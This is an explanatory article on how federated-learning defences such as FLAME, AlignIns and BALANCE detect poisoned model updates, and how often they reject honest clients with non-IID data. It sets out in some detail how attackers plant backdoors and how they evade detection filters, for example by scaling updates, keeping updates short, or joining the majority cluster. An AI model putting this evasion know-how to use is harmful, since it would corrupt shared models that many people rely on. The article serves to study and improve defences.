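# How FLAME, AlignIns and BALANCE detect poisoned updates in federated learning, and when they reject honest participants

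## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the need for something to compare them with

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine what it computes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind.

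In federated learning, whoever combines the participants' changes to the model cannot see the data behind them, so a participant can deliberately send a change that damages the model. FLAME, AlignIns and BALANCE try to detect such changes. FLAME and AlignIns run on a central server that sees every participant's change, while BALANCE, which surveys often list beside them, was built for networks without a server. All three judge a change by comparing it with something else, so they can mistake an unusual participant for a hostile one.

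### One round, with and without a server

Where there is a server, the participants are clients. In each round of federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, makes a few passes over its data with stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on a handful of examples) and arrives at its own model $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is that client's model update. The server then takes a weighted average:

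$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the round's clients hold, so a client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives all clients the same weight because a malicious client could otherwise claim an enormous dataset to gain more influence.

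It is not obvious that averaging parameters should work. McMahan and colleagues tried it on two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Every round of federated averaging begins from a shared model, which also makes updates comparable because they are all displacements from the same point.

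Decentralised learning has no central server. The participants, called nodes, are connected by a communication graph, and each exchanges models only with its neighbours. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (2017) introduced a widely used version, decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent. In each iteration, a node computes a gradient on its own data, averages its model with those of its neighbours, and applies the gradient to the average. The averaging weights form a mixing matrix with one row and one column per node. *Time-varying Mixing Matrix Design for Energy-efficient Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) gives the usual conditions on this matrix: the weight between two different nodes can be non-zero only if an edge joins them, the matrix is symmetric, and every row and column sums to one.

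Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, the paper that introduced BALANCE, write the round with the training first. Node $i$ trains its model to get an intermediate model $w_i^{t+1/2}$, sends it to its neighbours $N_i$, receives theirs, and computes

$$w_i^{t+1} = \alpha\, w_i^{t+1/2} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\{w_j^{t+1/2} : j \in N_i\}$$

The mixing weight α is the weight a node gives its own model, and AGG is the rule it uses to combine the models it received, in the simplest case their mean. The default experiment has 20 nodes with ten neighbours each and sets α to 0.5, so under plain averaging each neighbour would supply 5% of a node's next model.

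This process gives each node its own model instead of producing a global one. Each node receives models only from its neighbours. Some honest nodes may have several malicious neighbours while others have none, and a malicious node can send different models to different neighbours.

### Two kinds of damage

A poisoned update is one that an attacker has crafted directly or produced by training on altered data. The simplest way to alter the data is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of images but not the images themselves. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of relabelling pictures of a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h.

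Some attackers want a model that is bad at everything. Others want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of an image. These attackers want the model to behave on every other input as it would have without the attack.

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of attack on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Without an attack, plain federated averaging misread 4% of the test images. In one attack, malicious clients sent updates computed to push the global model away from the direction it was moving, and the error rose to 28%. In another, they added images with a trigger and a false label to their data, trained on the mixture, and multiplied the resulting update by 100 so that averaging would not dilute it. The final model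 gave the attacker's label to every image with the trigger but misread only 2% of ordinary images, so an operator who looked only at the error rate would have preferred it to the model trained without an attack.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a server can defeat crude attacks on a model's overall performance by checking how well the uploaded models perform, and they designed FLAME to defend against backdoors. AlignIns also mainly targets backdoors. Fang and colleagues test BALANCE against both kinds of attack.

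### Honest updates that point different ways

Honest participants often send dissimilar updates because their data differ, which makes poisoned updates harder to detect. McMahan and colleagues observed at the outset that one person's phone will not hold a representative sample of everybody's data. Such data is usually called non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed").

Suppose two honest clients are learning to read digits. Four fifths of the first client's images are 1s, four fifths of the second's are 7s, and the remaining fifth is spread evenly over the other nine digits. Fang and colleagues use this degree of skew for MNIST. The shared model is still untrained and gives each digit a probability of 10%. Its last layer has one bias per digit, a number that makes that digit a more or less likely answer for every image. Under the standard training loss, the first gradient step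 changes each bias in proportion to the digit's share of the client's images minus the probability the model currently gives it. For the first client, that is 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70 for the digit 1 and about 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 for the digit 7. For the second client, these two values are reversed. Across all ten biases, the angle between the two honest updates is about 96 degrees, slightly more than the 90 degrees expected of unrelated updates.

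An attacker might hold equal numbers of every digit and relabel all the 7s as 1s. The attacker's biases then move by +0.10 for the 1 and −0.10 for the 7, the same signs as the first honest client's, and the other biases do not change. The attacker's step is also about five times shorter than that client's, so anyone who measured distance from a client with perfectly balanced data, whose biases would not move at all, would suspect the honest client first. Ten biases are a tiny part of a network, and it may well be possible to tell the two apart from the other parameters, but more training data for each client would not remove the difficulty.

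Experimenters usually set the skew with a single number, the Dirichlet concentration. The lower it is, the more unevenly they split each class among the participants. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) use 0.5 by default and vary it from 0.1 to 1.0 in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, the paper that introduced AlignIns. Dao and colleagues found 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different papers on backdoors, which is one reason results from two papers can rarely be compared directly.

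### Counting a filter's mistakes

Imagine a round with 20 clients, of which 4 are attackers. A filter inspects the updates and rejects 7 of them.

| | Rejected | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Honest clients | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned updates that the filter rejects, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest updates that it rejects, here 4 of 16, or 25%. Although the FPR is much lower than the TPR, 4 of the 7 rejected updates are honest, because honest updates outnumber poisoned ones four to one. In a round without any attacker, a filter with the same FPR would reject updates from 5 of the 20 clients.

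Two more measures describe the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which it gives the output the attacker wants. If the finished model in the example labels 900 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly and gives the attacker's label to 50 of 1,000 triggered ones, its clean accuracy is 90% and its ASR is 5%.

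These figures would look good in a results table but would give no information about the four honest clients. Papers on defences tend to report the model's scores first. Xu and colleagues evaluate AlignIns by clean accuracy, ASR (which they call "backdoor attack accuracy") and the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Fang and colleagues report the highest test error and the highest ASR among the honest nodes. A filter can do well on all of these measures while rejecting a large share of the honest participants, if those who remain have enough data of every kind.

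Leaving out honest updates makes the model less accurate. Cao and colleagues tested several defences with no attacker present on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Plain averaging had an error rate of 16%. Taking the median of each parameter gave 25%, and Krum, a rule that keeps only one client's update per round, gave 54%. They attribute the gap to the updates that such rules leave out. Krum is an extreme case because it would discard 99 out of 100 updates, far more than a filter with a false positive rate of 25%.

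The average also doesn't show which honest clients are rejected. A filter that looks for outliers is most likely to reject those whose data are rare. In the split that Fang and colleagues use, 80% of the images of any one digit go to one group of clients, which with 20 clients and ten digits means about two of them. If a filter rejected the two clients holding most of the 7s in every round, its FPR would be only 12.5% in the example above, but the model would train without 80% of the 7s. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their theory that differences between clients may lead a server to confuse malicious updates with those of honest clients who hold outlying data. If a filter rejects a hospital with unusual patients, the shared model will fit those patients badly.

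### A trusted dataset, the other participants, or oneself

Whatever a detector compares an update with is its reference. The most direct choice is data that somebody has checked. In Cao and colleagues' FLTrust, the service provider collects a small clean "root dataset", 100 examples by default, and the server trains on it in every round as if it were a client. This yields a server update $\Delta_0$. Each client's update $\Delta_i$ then gets a trust score:

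$$\mathrm{TS}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_0\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An update at 90° or more to the server's gets no weight. The server rescales the other updates to the length of its own, so that no participant gains influence by sending a very large one, and then averages them, weighted by trust score.

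On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error stayed between 18% and 20% under every attack tested. Because the comparison doesn't involve counting clients, attackers don't succeed just by being numerous. Depending on the dataset, FLTrust held up against attacks designed for it with 40% to 60% of clients malicious.

But a root dataset has to resemble the task. With no attack, the error on CIFAR-10 was 21% when 60% of the root examples came from a single class. When 80% did, the error was 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The two digit-reading clients above show how this can happen. If the server's root data looked like the second client's, the first client's biases would move at more than a right angle to the server's.

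Dao and colleagues also object on principle, arguing that a server with clean data contradicts the promise of privacy on which federated learning rests. Cao and colleagues would answer that a provider need not take the data from clients, because it can pay people to label a hundred digits, and Google had its own employees type on its keyboard. That works for digits and typing but much less well for rare diseases. In *FIDELIS*, Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025) worry that trusted validation data from public or collected sources may be unrepresentative or may itself be poisoned. Their own detector still depends on a public dataset that they assume is clean, which suggests that such data is hard to do without.

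FLAME and AlignIns have no data known to be clean, so they compare each update with those of the other participants. FLAME keeps the largest group of similar models and assumes that attackers make up less than half of the clients. AlignIns compares the signs of each update's largest parameters with the majority sign across the round, checks the update's direction against the current global model, and rejects clients whose scores lie far from the median. The updates that supply the majority or the median are the reference population. Both methods therefore assume that most participants are honest and that honest participants send similar updates. Non-IID data make the second assumption less reliable.

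BALANCE cannot compare an update with those of all participants, because a node sees only its neighbours' models and most of those neighbours may be malicious. Instead, the node compares each neighbour's model with its own and accepts it only if the two are close enough. The node can be sure that nobody has tampered with its own training, but it has to assume that honest neighbours' models resemble its own.

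Fang and colleagues also adapted FLTrust, as a baseline, to a network without a server. Their version dropped the trusted dataset, and each node instead scored its neighbours' models against its own. On MNIST, the error reached 88% under one attack and the ASR reached 73% under another. The original FLTrust compares the angles of updates, but this version compares the angles of whole models, which point in much the same direction when they start from the same point. This probably explains part of the failure.

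Using a node's own model as the reference has a further difficulty. In these experiments, four fifths of a node's data belong to one class, the same skew that ruined FLTrust's root dataset on CIFAR-10. The node's model is less one-sided than its data because it has been averaged with neighbours' models in earlier rounds, but only with those the node accepted.

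## FLAME: keeping the majority cluster of models

Nguyen and colleagues presented FLAME at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. The server first compares the models with one another and rejects those outside the largest dense group. It then shortens unusually long updates, averages the remaining models with equal weights and adds random noise to the result.

Nguyen and colleagues did not expect the filter to catch every poisoned model. Attackers control their own training, so they can make a poisoned model resemble the honest ones as closely as they like, although this tends to weaken the backdoor. The filter is meant to remove the most harmful models, leaving clipping and noise to counter the rest.

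### Measuring the angles

The server computes a cosine distance for every pair of the models $W_i$ that clients return after training the previous global model $G_{t-1}$:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}$$

This is one minus the cosine similarity, so a smaller number means a smaller angle. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs.

The paper describes the distance between clients as the angle between their updates, but its formula and algorithm compare whole models. This makes clients look more alike than their updates are, as in the serverless version of FLTrust. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that attackers cannot change the distance by multiplying an update by a large number, because the update's direction stays the same. This argument fails when whole models are compared, because enlarging an update turns the resulting model further away from the direction of the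 shared starting model.

### Why HDBSCAN finds only one cluster

The server now has to find a group of models that lie close together. Auror, an earlier defence, always sorted the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one, so it removed honest clients even when nobody was attacking. Attackers could also evade it by having some of their number send random models as decoys. The decoys formed the smaller group, and the backdoored models were grouped with the honest ones.

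FLAME uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that determines the number of groups and can leave points ungrouped. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes the version that FLAME follows. If any two models closer than some threshold are linked, every model stands alone when the threshold is very low. As the threshold rises, models form groups and the groups merge until only one remains. To avoid trying every threshold, HDBSCAN finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the models with the smallest total length. It then goes through those links from shortest to longest, joining two groups at each one.

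The algorithm then goes through this hierarchy in the opposite direction, from the single large group downwards. Whenever a group breaks in two, HDBSCAN compares both parts with a minimum cluster size that the user has chosen. If both parts are large enough, it counts them as two clusters. If only one is, the cluster continues under its old identity and the points in the smaller part have merely dropped out. If neither is, the cluster has disappeared at that density, as *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains. HDBSCAN scores each cluster by how long its members stay together:

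$$\mathrm{stability}(C) = \sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{1}{d_{\text{out}}(x)} - \frac{1}{d_{\text{in}}(C)}\right)$$

As the threshold falls, the cluster $C$ appears at $d_{\text{in}}(C)$, and the point $x$ drops out of it at the lower threshold $d_{\text{out}}(x)$. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters with the highest total stability and labels all other points as noise, which here means outliers.

With N clients in the round, FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to N/2 + 1. Two clusters of that size would need N + 2 models, so HDBSCAN can never find more than one. According to the paper's appendix, HDBSCAN considers every group in the hierarchy with at least that minimum number of models and uses the stability score to pick the one with the most even density. The server rejects every model outside that cluster.

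Suppose that eight of ten clients are honest. Four of the honest clients have similar data, and their models are within 0.02 of one another. Two attackers have trained models within 0.03 of those four. The other four honest clients have a different kind of data. Their models are also within 0.02 of one another, but the smallest distance between them and the other six models is 0.06. At a threshold of 0.03, the first four honest models and the two poisoned ones form a group of six, which is just large enough to count as a cluster. At 0.06, all ten models join. The group of six has the more even density. If HDBSCAN picks it, the server averages both poisoned models into the global model and rejects four honest clients, even though their models were as close to one another as the four honest models it kept.

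Another of FLAME's settings makes it easier for attackers to join the majority. HDBSCAN normally limits the effect of stray points between two groups by replacing the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: the distance itself, and each point's distance to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. This pushes isolated points further away. FLAME sets $k$ to 1, and since no other point is closer than the nearest neighbour, the largest number is always the original distance and the protection has no effect. According to the documentation of the hdbscan software library, a single badly placed point can then join two separate groups. Attackers can place such points deliberately.

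### Clipping and noise

After the filter, the server limits the length of the updates it has kept. It measures how far each client's model has moved from the global model, $e_i = \|W_i - G_{t-1}\|$, and takes the median of these lengths as the clipping bound $S_t$. Each model that passed the filter then becomes

$$W_i^{c} = G_{t-1} + \min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{e_i}\right)(W_i - G_{t-1})$$

If the median update length is 2 and an update has length 10, the server divides that update by 5. Updates shorter than the median stay as they are. The server computes the median over all clients, including those the filter rejected. As long as most clients are honest, the median therefore lies between the shortest and longest honest update lengths, even if the filter has made mistakes. Even without an attack, about half the updates are longer than the median, so clipping also shrinks many honest updates.

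Honest updates become shorter as training goes on, so Nguyen and colleagues recalculate the bound in every round. In their tests on network traffic, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 0%. With a fixed bound of 10, the ASR was 100% when attackers poisoned at least 35% of their training data.

The noise is for poisoned models that are neither far from the others in direction nor unusually long. After averaging, the server adds to each parameter a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

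$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The formula comes from differential privacy, a method for hiding whether a particular record was in a dataset. If one record changes, the probability of any given result can grow by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. Nguyen and colleagues treat the poisoned data as the changed records. If training gives nearly the same result with and without them, the model cannot have learned the backdoor. The noise needed for this depends on how much the poisoned data could alter the result. The server cannot measure that without seeing the data, so it uses the clipping bound $S_t$ as an estimate.

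The guarantee is only useful when ε is small. Nguyen and colleagues set ε to 395 for network traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text. Even at 395, the guarantee allows a probability to grow by a factor of about $10^{171}$, which rules out practically nothing. Their proof also covers only linear models. The evidence that the noise works therefore comes from experiments.

In one experiment, 40 of 100 clients attacked a model trained to recognise malicious network traffic. With noise as the only defence, reducing the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% required a noise level σ of 0.10, which left clean accuracy at 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a σ of 0.01 was enough, and clean accuracy stayed at 100%. This result supports combining filtering, clipping and noise.

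### What FLAME assumes

FLAME treats each round separately, so attackers must make up less than half of the clients in every round, not just less than half of all clients. If a server draws 10 clients at random from 100, of whom 25 are attackers, at least half of those drawn will be attackers in about one round in 15. Nguyen and colleagues tested rounds of varying size with 25 attackers among 100 clients, and FLAME removed the backdoor every time, but they drew 60 to 90 clients per round, so attackers never made up more than 42% of a round. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) used similar settings with random sampling. The attack success rate kept rising and jumped in rounds where malicious clients outnumbered honest ones.

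The server must also be able to compare all the models. Nguyen and colleagues built a more private version in which each client splits its model into two shares and sends one to each of two servers that do not collude. Neither server can read a model, but together they can compute every distance. A round with 100 clients and the text model took about six hours. No node in a decentralised network sees all the models, so FLAME cannot be used there without changes, although researchers have since tried it in that setting.

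Finally, FLAME needs honest models to be close together, because it rejects any model outside the dense region. An honest client with unusual data can easily produce such a model. Nguyen and colleagues say that FLAME makes no specific assumptions about how data are distributed among clients. This is a fair claim about attackers, who may send whatever they like, but not about honest clients.

### How many honest clients the rule can exclude

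The minimum cluster size limits how many honest clients the server can reject. The server keeps at least N/2 + 1 of the N models, so it rejects at most N/2 − 1, which is four when there are ten clients. If two of the ten are attackers and the server keeps both, it can reject up to four of the eight honest clients (50%). If it rejects both attackers, it can reject at most two honest clients (25%). With no attackers, it can still reject four of the ten.

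For an even number of clients N, of whom m are attackers, the highest possible FPR is

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\max} = \frac{N/2 - 1}{N - m}$$

This is the case in which every attacker gets into the cluster. If the server rejects all of them, the numerator falls by m.

| Clients | Attackers | Most honest clients rejected if all attackers are kept | Most honest clients rejected if all attackers are rejected |
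|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 10 | 2 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 100 | 10 | 49 of 90 (54%) | 39 of 90 (43%) |
| 100 | 25 | 49 of 75 (65%) | 24 of 75 (32%) |
| 200 | 80 | 99 of 120 (83%) | 19 of 120 (16%) |

Adding attackers raises the limit if they join the majority and lowers it if they don't. FLAME may reject fewer participants than these limits allow, and it rejects nobody if HDBSCAN returns all N models.

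### The tests of 2022

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on three main tasks: predicting the next word in Reddit posts, classifying CIFAR-10 images, and detecting intrusions in the network traffic of smart-home devices, where the backdoors let malware pass as normal traffic. In their main attack, "constrain-and-scale", attackers train a poisoned model to stay close to the honest ones and then adjust the length of its update. They also tried three other attacks on CIFAR-10. In a distributed attack, each malicious client plants part of the trigger. An "edge-case" attack uses rare kinds of input as triggers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the poisoned model within a fixed distance of the global one.

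| Attack and data | ASR without defence | ASR with FLAME | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale, Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale, network traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Distributed, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
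| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

Accuracy on Reddit was only 22.7% even without an attack, because predicting somebody's next word is hard. With FLAME, accuracy fell by less than 0.4 percentage points under constrain-and-scale, which matches the loss the paper claims, but by 5 points in the edge-case test and 3.7 in the PGD test. FLAME still did much better than most of the alternatives. On CIFAR-10 under constrain-and-scale, taking the median of each parameter also stopped the backdoor but left an accuracy of 50.1%, and a defence based on differential privacy alone left 78.9%.

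The paper also reports how well the clustering separated the clients, using unusual definitions. Its "true-positive rate" is the share of rejected models that were poisoned, and its "true-negative rate" is the share of kept models that were honest. For constrain-and-scale, these rates were 22.2% and 100% on Reddit, 23.8% and 86.2% on CIFAR-10, and 59.5% and 100% on network traffic. On Reddit, FLAME therefore caught all the attackers, but more than three quarters of the models it rejected were honest. Under the usual definitions, the same Reddit figures would mean that FLAME missed most of the attackers and never rejected an honest client.

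For two of the datasets, the actual numbers can be worked out from the results of other defences. On Reddit, the single model that Krum kept was poisoned, as were 9.1% of the models it rejected, which fits 9 out of 99, so there were 100 clients, 10 of them attackers. FLAME rejected all 10, and if these made up 22.2% of its rejections, it rejected 45 clients, 35 of them honest. The same calculation for network traffic gives 25 attackers and 42 rejections. For a further test on network traffic, the paper states the number of clients and attackers.

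| Test | Attackers rejected | Honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10 of 10 | 35 of 90 (39%) |
| Network traffic | 25 of 25 | 17 of 75 (23%) |
| Network traffic, several backdoors at once | 40 of 40 | 2 of 60 (3%) |

On Reddit, FLAME rejected more than a third of the honest clients, close to the limit of 39 for a round in which the server also rejects all ten attackers. Clean accuracy was still only 0.4 points below that of a model trained without any attack, so the headline results barely reflect this loss. Reddit is also the dataset in which each client is a real person with their own way of writing.

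Nguyen and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to join the majority. Of 200 clients, 80 were attackers, and each poisoned a random share of its data between 5% and 20%. This produced models ranging from nearly honest to clearly poisoned, with no gap where the clustering could separate them. When the filter was the only defence, the attack success rate was 100%. None of the models it rejected were poisoned, while about two thirds of those it kept were. The cluster must therefore have included all 80 attackers and only about 40 of the 120 honest clients, with the other 80 or so rejected.

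With clipping and noise added, the ASR fell to 0% and clean accuracy was 100%, although the filter still rejected mostly honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues explain that poisoned models this close to honest ones carry a weak backdoor, which the noise can remove. In an extended version of August 2023, they made the same point in response to two papers that claimed to have bypassed FLAME. One team had implemented only the clustering and corrected its claim. The other team introduced an attack called 3DFed, but FLAME stopped it when Nguyen and colleagues ran the published code against the complete defence. Testing the clustering alone therefore gives little evidence of whether FLAME stops a backdoor, but it does show which honest clients FLAME rejects, because clipping and noise come later and cannot bring a rejected client back.

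To test the effect of non-IID data, Nguyen and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups, one per image class, and varied the share of each client's images that came from its group's class. At low shares, every model that FLAME kept was honest. At high shares, the clustering no longer detected the poisoned models, but the ASR under constrain-and-scale stayed at 0%. Clean accuracy was 91.9% when the share was 60% and 91.0% when each client had images of only one class. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this small drop to FLAME adding more noise.

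They measured this in a single round, when the global model had almost finished training, and they note that this partly explains why accuracy fell so little. A model that has already learned all ten classes will not forget one when a single round leaves out the clients who hold it. Rejecting the same clients from the start could do much more harm. In a separate test without attackers, on network traffic and from a randomly initialised model, FLAME needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and at most 4, to reach 99% of the accuracy of undefended training. This suggests the filter need not prevent learning when clients do similar work, but the test did not vary how much their data differed. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports less favourable results, with FLAME's detection accuracy between 57% and 90% across several attacks, numbers of clients and degrees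 of skew.

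## How often FLAME rejects honest clients whose data differ

Nguyen and colleagues did not report FLAME's false-positive rate (FPR) directly, but readers can work it out from their other figures. Li and Dai measured it in *BackdoorIndicator* (2024). They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.2, which they describe as severe, and the server drew ten clients per round. From round 1,200, one of the ten was always an attacker, who spent 250 rounds planting a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels. Li and Dai set the honest clients' learning rate, which controls how far a model moves at each training step, to 0.05 and varied the attacker's.

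| Attacker's learning rate | TPR | FPR | ASR with FLAME | ASR without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 44.2% | 83.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.055 | 100.0% | 33.6% | 13.0% | 88.1% |

Because FLAME always keeps at least six of ten models, it can reject at most four of the nine honest clients (44.4%) if it keeps the attacker, and three of the nine (33.3%) if it rejects the attacker. The measured rates are very close to these limits. The last rate is slightly over its limit, perhaps because the average includes a few rounds without an attacker, in which FLAME can reject four of ten honest clients.

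In every row, FLAME rejected about four clients per round, whatever the attacker did. The FPR falls towards the bottom of the table only because the attacker is one of the four. Multi-Krum, an older rule that keeps a fixed number of the updates closest to the others, had the same FPR as FLAME in the first and last rows. Nguyen and colleagues chose HDBSCAN so that FLAME would not have to reject a group of clients in every round, but here HDBSCAN seems to have tightened the cluster until only the minimum of six clients remained.

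Li and Dai found much the same in 47 other combinations of training method, trigger and starting round. FLAME's FPR was always between 43.2% and 44.3%, and it never caught more than 5.2% of the poisoned updates. With more even data, at Dirichlet concentrations of 0.5 and 0.9, the FPR was still 44.3% when the attacker used the lowest learning rate. These experiments cannot show whether uneven data raise FLAME's FPR, because FLAME was already rejecting as many clients as it could when the data were split most evenly. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' own tests, however, it rejected only 2 of 60 honest clients.

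### How a mild attack joins the majority

FLAME caught the attacker less often than a filter that rejects clients at random, which would have caught it in four rounds out of ten. According to Li and Dai, this happens because when honest clients have very different data, a poisoned update made with a small learning rate can be closer to an honest update than two honest updates are to each other.

Suppose that two honest updates have length 1 and are at right angles. The distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. A poisoned update of length 0.2 can be at most 1.2 away from either of them, whichever way it points. This would not matter if FLAME compared the directions of updates, but its formula compares whole models that all started from $G_{t-1}$. If the updates are small and roughly at right angles to that starting model, the cosine distance is approximately

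$$c_{ij} \approx \frac{\|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2}{2\,\|G_{t-1}\|^2}$$

FLAME's measure then depends on the Euclidean distance between updates, much like Multi-Krum's. A short update leaves the attacker's model near the common starting point, in the middle of the honest models. An honest client whose data the current model fits badly tends to make a long update, so its model ends up at the edge of the group.

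Rejecting honest clients also gives any attacker that FLAME misses a larger share of the average. If FLAME rejects four honest clients out of ten clients in total, a single attacker's share rises from a tenth to a sixth. Li and Dai say this is why the backdoor worked better with FLAME than with no defence in the first three rows of the table. The effect grows with the number of attackers. With four attackers among the ten clients, FLAME caught none of them and rejected 61.6% of the honest clients. This left an average of between two and three honest clients per round, so the attackers' share rose from 40% to about 63%.

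Li and Dai describe FLAME's later steps slightly differently from Nguyen and colleagues. In Li and Dai's version, the server takes the median length of only the accepted updates and adds noise to each update separately. These differences could affect the ASR but not the FPR.

Li and Dai were also promoting a rival method, BackdoorIndicator. In it, the server first trains the global model on unrelated images with random labels, then sends it to the clients. Ordinary training erases what the model learned from these images, while training on a backdoor tends to preserve it, so the server rejects any returned model that still predicts the random labels. In the four tests in the table, Li and Dai report a TPR of at least 96% and an FPR of 15% to 21% for BackdoorIndicator.

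### Other ways for data to differ

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing defences, including FLAME and FLTrust, and promoted none of its own. It used five image datasets and one of loan applications. By default, the server drew 25 of 100 clients per round. Attackers made up 30% of clients, and each poisoned a fifth of its data and planted one part of the trigger.

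| What differed between clients | How Ye and colleagues produced the difference | Effect on the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Two or three classes per client, or a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1 or 0.5 | Large, and worse with more uneven splits |
| Appearance | Noise of a different strength for each client, or handwriting from different people | Small |
| Amount of data | A Dirichlet concentration of 0.5 for the number of examples | Weakened FLAME and two others |
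| Several things at once | One state's loan applications per client | Seven of the nine failed, including FLAME |

Ye and colleagues recorded the true-negative rate, the share of honest clients that a filter keeps, averaged over all rounds. The FPR is 100% minus this figure. However, they judged defences only by ASR and accuracy, calling a defence successful if it brought the ASR below 20% and lowered accuracy by at most three points. In a round of 25 clients with seven attackers, FLAME could therefore reject all seven along with five of the 18 honest clients (28%) and still count as successful.

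FLAME passed in most settings, but on CIFAR-10 it failed at a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, where the attack success rate was still 92%. Ye and colleagues found that honest models moved apart as the data became more uneven, but HDBSCAN still worked up to a point because it treats every model it cannot fit into the largest cluster as malicious. They consider this a strength, since scattered honest models are not enough to let attackers through. But the same rule also rejects honest clients whose models fall outside that cluster, and FLAME's success with moderately uneven data may depend on rejecting them.

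Ye and colleagues varied the concentration in steps and estimated that FLAME starts to fail on CIFAR-10 at about 0.4. They recommend FLAME and two other filters where clients' data differ only mildly.

Ye and colleagues' results support Li and Dai's on mild attacks. In their tests with two classes per client, honest clients made three passes over their data in each round. FLAME failed when attackers made only one pass but worked when they made three or more. The two teams disagree about the effect of uneven data. Ye and colleagues found that the defences caught more attackers as the data became more even. In Li and Dai's tests, with the attacker's learning rate at 0.055, FLAME caught every poisoned update at a concentration of 0.2 but only 54% at 0.9, where the data were more even. The experiments differ in the number of clients per round, the number of attackers and the kind of trigger,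 so it is hard to say why the results conflict.

Ye and colleagues also constructed a case in which honest and malicious clients both trained the model to give one label to images that the other clients did not have. Each honest client held images of a single class, while the attackers attached one false label to unusual images. The server could not check whether a label was right, and eight of the nine defences failed. Only FoolsGold worked, because it looks for clients that are suspiciously similar to one another, and these attackers all had the same kind of images. Ye and colleagues point out that attackers could evade it by adding random noise to their updates.

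### Pardoning rejected clients

In *FedDLAD* (2025), Ding, Yang and Huang call the loss of honest clients "benign exclusion" and propose a rival method, also called FedDLAD, to reverse some of it. The method first uses an outlier score to divide clients into a trusted and an untrusted group. Next, it examines each parameter across all the updates and reverses the sign of any value far outside the usual range. It then judges the untrusted updates against the average of the trusted ones.

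The server computes the cosine similarity between each untrusted update and this reference, and drops every update with a similarity of zero or less. It pardons the most similar of the rest, up to a fixed number, and averages them, giving more weight to those closer to the reference. The final average weights the trusted and pardoned groups by their number of clients.

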